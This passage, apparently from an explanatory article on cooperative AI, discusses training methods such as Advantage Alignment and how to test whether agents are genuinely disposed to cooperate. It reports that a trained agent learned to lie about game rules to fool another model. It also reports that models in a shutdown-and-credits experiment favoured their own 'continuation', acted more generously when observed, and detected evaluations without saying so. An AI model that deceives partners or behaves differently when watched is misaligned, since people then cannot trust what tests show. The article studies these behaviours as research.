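$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k.$$

Here $A^1_t$ is the action's advantage for the player, and $A^2_t$ is its advantage for the partner. The sum measures how well earlier rounds went for the player, with recent rounds counting more because $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. $\beta$ sets the weight of the added term.

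Suppose that leaving the coins to the partner has an advantage of −1 for the player and +3 for the partner, and that $\beta\gamma$ is 1. If the player has done well lately and the sum is +1, the credit is $-1 + 3 = 2$, so training encourages leaving the coins. If the player has done badly and the sum is −1, the credit is $-1 - 3 = -4$, so training discourages it. The agent learns to help a partner when the game has been going well and to stop when it hasn't, much like a tit-for-tat player. It needs access to the partner's rewards only during training.

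The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for agents built on Qwen 2.5 7B:

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint reward | Joint reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
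| Advantage Alignment | Joint reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

With a greedy partner, an Advantage Alignment agent earned only 1.3 points less than a greedy agent would have. The result in the last row is less favorable, because the agent took somewhat more than its share from a partner that doesn't retaliate. The agent had learned to reciprocate, so it had little reason to hold back with a partner that gives unconditionally.

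Piche and colleagues next froze some agents and trained new, selfish ones against them. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, running with little reasoning, the selfish agent learned to lie about which hand beats which, often fooling the larger model. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, the selfish agent learned a similar trick. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the selfish agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned more.

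Simpler approaches didn't achieve this. Instructions to play tit-for-tat worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two division games, where it is harder to tell what counts as defecting. Training with more partners wasn't enough either. Advantage Alignment agents played about half their training games with earlier versions of themselves, which helped in one of the division games. But when Piche and colleagues kept those partners and removed the added term from the formula, the agents became greedy in every run. Weis and colleagues' selfish agents did learn to cooperate by training with a mixture of partners, but that mixture was probably much more varied than earlier versions of one agent.

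The method is also unreliable. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split still produced greedy agents, which partly explains why the average with a copy was 41.6 and not closer to 50. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to a model from another family, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed text. They hadn't adjusted the settings for Olmo, so the method might still work with more tuning.

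The games with greedy agents test Advantage Alignment with unfamiliar partners, but the score of 41.6 comes from each agent playing with itself, because Piche and colleagues always paired agents with the same random seed. Agents from separate runs might cooperate just as well, since Trust-and-Split has one obvious fair plan. But they might differ in how much greed they tolerate before retaliating, and then one agent could retaliate against the other's normal play.

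## What does failure with a stranger show about willingness to cooperate?

If one Advantage Alignment agent retaliates against another's normal play, both score badly. A Hanabi agent that misreads a stranger's hint also scores badly. The scores look alike, but only the retaliating agent withheld help it could have given. So the failure of self-play agents with new partners is far from enough to show that trained cooperation isn't general, and the same low scores support at least three different conclusions.

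### Habits, missing skill or too little variety

Cooperative training may teach habits tied to particular partners. An agent that always pulls lever 4 has learned everything that self-play rewarded. On this view, it is misleading to say that the agent learned to cooperate, because it learned one half of a joint routine. Jha and colleagues similarly write that agents able to work with others only in their training environment lack a more general notion of cooperation. There is good evidence of such habits, but cooperative training doesn't have to produce them. In two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap between agents' scores with training partners and with strangers by changing how strongly training rewarded randomness.

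A different conclusion is that the agents fail because they lack skill, and that we can't infer their motives from the failures. In a common-payoff game, agents want the same result whether they care only about their own score, only about their partner's or about both. None has a reason to defect, so we can't tell from a low score which kind of agent is playing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, using "miscoordination" for failures to cooperate among agents with the same goal and "conflict" for failures among agents with different goals.

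Their example of miscoordination uses two copies of GPT-3.5 as drivers who must make way for an ambulance. One copy was trained on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on a set of Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Nothing in the result suggests that either driver was unwilling to let the ambulance through.

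When two agents have different payoffs, one's ignorance of what the other prefers can still look like unwillingness to cooperate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes two researchers who each choose a problem to work on. One is happy with either problem as long as they work together, while the other strongly prefers problem C. If the first doesn't know this, they may choose different problems, although both would have preferred to collaborate on C.

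Hammond, Chan and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to decline as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but they warn that conflict could get worse. More capable agents are also better at pursuing their own side's interests.

The optimistic conclusion is that agents can learn to cooperate generally, but most have been trained too narrowly. The main evidence comes from Jha and colleagues, whose agents trained in many kitchens. Hammond, Chan and colleagues argue that an agent is also more likely to learn a cooperative disposition if its training environments reward cooperation. They recommend a curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks, since an agent can't learn from a task that needs complex cooperation until it has mastered easier ones.

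One agent can fit all three descriptions. It may have habits specific to its partners, lack the skill to replace them, and be able to learn that skill from more varied training. In each case, we still don't know how the agent would behave if it could gain by letting its partner down. Dafoe and colleagues mostly leave that question aside, since they define their field as improving agents' ability to find joint gains while taking the agents' basic preferences as given.

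### Two rules that earn the same reward

An invented example shows why training with one partner leaves much of an agent's behavior with other partners undetermined. In each round, a cook needs either a plate or an onion, and the agent can see which. Both score 1 point if the agent brings the right item and 0 otherwise. The training partner, Ada, always needs a plate.

The agent might learn the rule "bring a plate", or it might learn "bring whatever the cook needs". With Ada, both rules produce a plate every time. In general, if a routine $\pi_R$ and a helpful policy $\pi_H$ choose actions with the same probabilities after every history $h$ that can come up in training, they produce the same games and therefore the same average reward:

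$$\pi_R(\cdot \mid h) = \pi_H(\cdot \mid h)\ \text{ for all such } h \quad\Rightarrow\quad J(\pi_R, \text{Ada}) = J(\pi_H, \text{Ada}).$$

Training for longer doesn't help, because the reward is equal in every game. Exploring doesn't help either, because nothing the agent does will make Ada need an onion.

A third rule, "do whatever earns me the most", also fits. To separate it from the others, suppose the agent can sometimes keep the item and take 1.5 points for itself, leaving the cook with nothing. The table shows the cook's average score per round.

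| Test | "Bring a plate" | "Bring what the cook needs" | "Earn the most for myself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben, who moves differently but always needs a plate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo, who needs plates and onions equally often | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ada, when the agent can keep the item | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo, when the agent can keep the item | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Adding Cleo exposes the routine, but adding Ben does not, however unusual his movements are, because he calls for the same response as Ada. Moving the plates to another shelf would expose an agent that had learned "walk two squares left and pick something up", but not one that had learned "bring a plate".

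When both players receive the same reward, varying the cooks and kitchens cannot separate the helpful agent from the selfish one, because whatever is best for one player is best for the other. Separating them requires changing the payoffs. But if only the payoffs change, an agent that brings Ada a plate out of routine looks generous, since it will still bring the plate when it could profit by keeping it. Only combining Cleo with the offer gives the three agents different scores.

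Policies trained from scratch usually don't receive the payoffs as an input. If the offer first appears in the test, an agent may ignore it because it has never learned that keeping the item earns a reward. The designer would have to include the payoffs in the agent's input, vary them during training, and test the agent with payoff values and partners that it didn't encounter in training. A language model can read the offer, but it may then play the role that the instructions seem to call for.

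### Would simplicity or pretraining settle it?

Training can be more likely to find one rule than another even when both earn the same reward. The starting weights, the network's design and the learning algorithm also affect which one it finds, and they may favour simple rules. With hundreds of cooks, "bring what the cook needs" is much simpler than a separate instruction for each cook.

For an agent trained only with Ada, however, "bring a plate" is an even simpler rule than "help". A preference for simple rules therefore helps only when training is varied enough to make memorising difficult. A simple general rule may also be the wrong one, like "take the upper goal" in Zhang and colleagues' foraging game. "Earn the most for myself" is about as simple as "help", so a preference for simplicity gives little reason to expect an agent to learn to help rather than serve itself.

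To support the reply, researchers would need to train many agents to the same score and then test them on cases where the candidate rules lead to different actions. If simplicity favours general rules, the share of agents following them should rise as training partners become more varied, across different networks and learning algorithms. To show that simplicity favours a cooperative disposition, researchers would also need to make defection profitable in some of those cases.

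Pretraining might also teach a model what the reward doesn't specify. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of people helping strangers, so it doesn't have to learn the idea from Ada. In the driving experiment, the models without special training seldom failed. However, Hammond, Chan and colleagues note that human text can also teach vengefulness and the common mistake of treating a negotiation as if one side's gain must be the other's loss.

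In a 2024 experiment, models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, with later agents inheriting successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated 80 to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often fell below 60%. All these models had learned from human text, so learning from such text doesn't always produce the same disposition to cooperate. The experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the companies' later training.

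Stronger evidence would come from comparing models that differ only in their pretraining text, for example with and without stories of people who help strangers even though it leaves them worse off. Researchers would give each model the same further training, then test it with unfamiliar partners. Any effect of the pretraining text would have to survive that further training, and it might not. Piche and colleagues' small models started out somewhat cooperative but drifted into defection when trained to earn points for themselves.

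### Cooperators that look alike

Even an agent that cooperates when defecting would pay could be following one of several rules. Some agents cooperate unconditionally. Others reciprocate, like tit-for-tat, and others cooperate only with agents similar to themselves. In a group of similar cooperators, all of them cooperate in every round, so nobody watching the group could tell them apart. Other partners bring out the differences:

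| Partner | Unconditional | Reciprocal | Similarity-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Different, cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Similar, defects | Cooperates | Stops | Cooperates |
| Different, defects | Cooperates | Stops | Defects |

The table assumes a repeated game and an agent that judges similarity by some signal other than the partner's latest moves.

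Favouring similar agents can be a stable strategy even in a single round. In an example from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), two players each set a threshold. Each then sees the difference between the thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the total is no higher than its own threshold. A player that cooperates gives the other player 3 points, and a player that defects gets 1 point itself.

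If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate and earn 3 points. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time and gains an average of 0.2 points. But the players are now less similar, so its partner defects 10% of the time, which lowers the first player's average score by 0.3 points. An unconditional cooperator can't sustain such an arrangement, because its partner loses nothing by defecting.

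Kundu and colleagues cite a study in which language models' cooperation depended on whether they expected a partner to reason similarly, not on whether the partner was the same model. An agent like that could cooperate with a stranger from another company and defect against a copy of itself that had different instructions.

The difference matters most to outsiders, because agents that favour their own kind may cooperate perfectly with each other at everyone else's expense. Dafoe and colleagues warn that better cooperation within a group can harm those it excludes.

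### Varying the partner, the task and the temptation

A test of disposition would therefore have to independently vary how familiar the partner is, how familiar the task is, and how much the agent gains by defecting. Cross-play varies only the partner. Jha and colleagues varied the partner and the kitchen, but the agents always shared the same payoff, so none could gain by defecting. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* varied the characters and the stories in situations where interests partly conflicted. However, an agent in these scenarios could reach its own goal only by finding mutual gains, so a selfish agent with good social skills should do well in them.

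The gain from defecting has to include later consequences, since repeated play can make cooperation profitable even for a selfish agent. Take Morri and colleagues' payoffs (3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector) and the standard model that *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* describes, in which each round has probability $\delta$ of being followed by another and the game lasts $1/(1-\delta)$ rounds on average. With a partner who cooperates until betrayed and then always defects, cooperating throughout is at least as good as defecting throughout if

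$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 4 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta \geq \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

When $\delta$ is only 0.2, cooperating earns 3.75 points and defecting 4.25, and cooperation begins to say something about disposition.

An even better test would raise the incentive to defect in steps and record when the agent stops cooperating. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) grades cooperativeness this way, on a scale from −3 to +3. Near 0, a moderate incentive can override the agent's tendency to cooperate or not. At −2 or +2, only very high stakes, such as survival, can override it, and at −3 or +3 nothing does. An agent at +3 keeps collaborating even when the task clearly calls for something else, so the highest score isn't the ideal.

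The conditions without temptation act as a control for skill. They show whether the agent can work with a given partner on a given task at all, which it must be able to do before its behaviour under temptation means much. The results might then fall into these patterns:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Fails with new partners even when defecting gains nothing | Missing skill or partner-specific habits; no evidence about willingness |
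| Fails on new tasks even with familiar partners | It can't do the job, so the test says little about cooperation |
| Succeeds with new partners and tasks until defecting pays | General coordination skill without a cooperative disposition |
| Resists temptation only with familiar or similar partners | Loyalty to a group, or an expectation that similar partners will choose alike |
| Resists temptation with all partners, but only on familiar tasks | A cooperative habit tied to the task |
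| Resists temptation everywhere, but stops with partners who defect | General reciprocity |
| Resists temptation everywhere, even with partners who defect | Unconditional cooperation, or failure to notice the temptation |

The last row needs a further check, because an agent that doesn't understand the offer will also turn it down. Researchers could make the same offer when accepting it wouldn't harm anyone else. An agent that takes the points then, but turns them down when taking them would harm a partner, has understood the choice.

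### A partial test on current models

Perrault and Wilder (2026) come closest to this test in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. They told language models that each had to earn credits on a platform to pay for its upkeep or be shut down. In each round, the model chose between options that set the work and pay for itself and another model. Perrault and Wilder varied the payoffs, the description of the other model, and whether future partners would see the choice. The setting stayed much the same, so the experiment tests the effects of partner and temptation but hardly tests the effect of the task.

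The reasoning depends on changes that should affect a model's behavior under one explanation but not under another. If a model is more generous when its choices are public, concern for its reputation is probably involved. If changing the partner's description changes the model's behavior but not what it can expect to gain, the model seems to value some partners more than others for their own sake. If the behavior stays the same, that proves nothing, because the model might value both partners equally.

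GPT Sol 5.6 valued a partner's credits as highly as its own when the partner was its "continuation", its "fork" or a model with similar goals. It often accepted its own shutdown to give its continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork, although the prompt described both as exact duplicates of its conversation so far. It was more generous to most partners when its choices were public. Perrault and Wilder conclude that Sol cares about partners close to itself and is mainly strategic with others. But a model that regards a continuation as its own future may be acting out of self-interest. GLM 5.3 behaved much like Sol, but put more weight on keeping any partner running.

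Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every partner's credits as much as its own and accepted shutdown to keep others running, and it behaved much the same whether or not its choices were public. Its cooperation looked unconditional, but a few sentences in the prompt could change it. When the prompt said that the choice was part of a repeated evaluation and that a model's average credits would measure success, Fable began to favour copies of itself. It was also more willing to let a partner shut down if that partner spent its spare credits on video games. Because the partners never made choices that affected Fable, the experiment doesn't show whether it would keep helping a partner that refused to help in return.

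Perrault and Wilder themselves doubt that current models have stable dispositions of this kind, and expect results from one setting to be poor predictors of results in another. The models may also have been responding to the test itself. GLM mentioned that the situation might be an evaluation or simulation in 19% of its ordinary responses. Even when told that it was in an evaluation, it said so only 46% of the time, so a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

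Choosing partners for the tests is also a problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's capability to do something from its propensity to do it once deployed, and notes that propensity depends on whom the agent meets. A company that runs all the agents in a system can build realistic partners for its tests. On an open network, the possible partners are unlimited and keep changing, so results go out of date and testers have to rely more on measures of capability.
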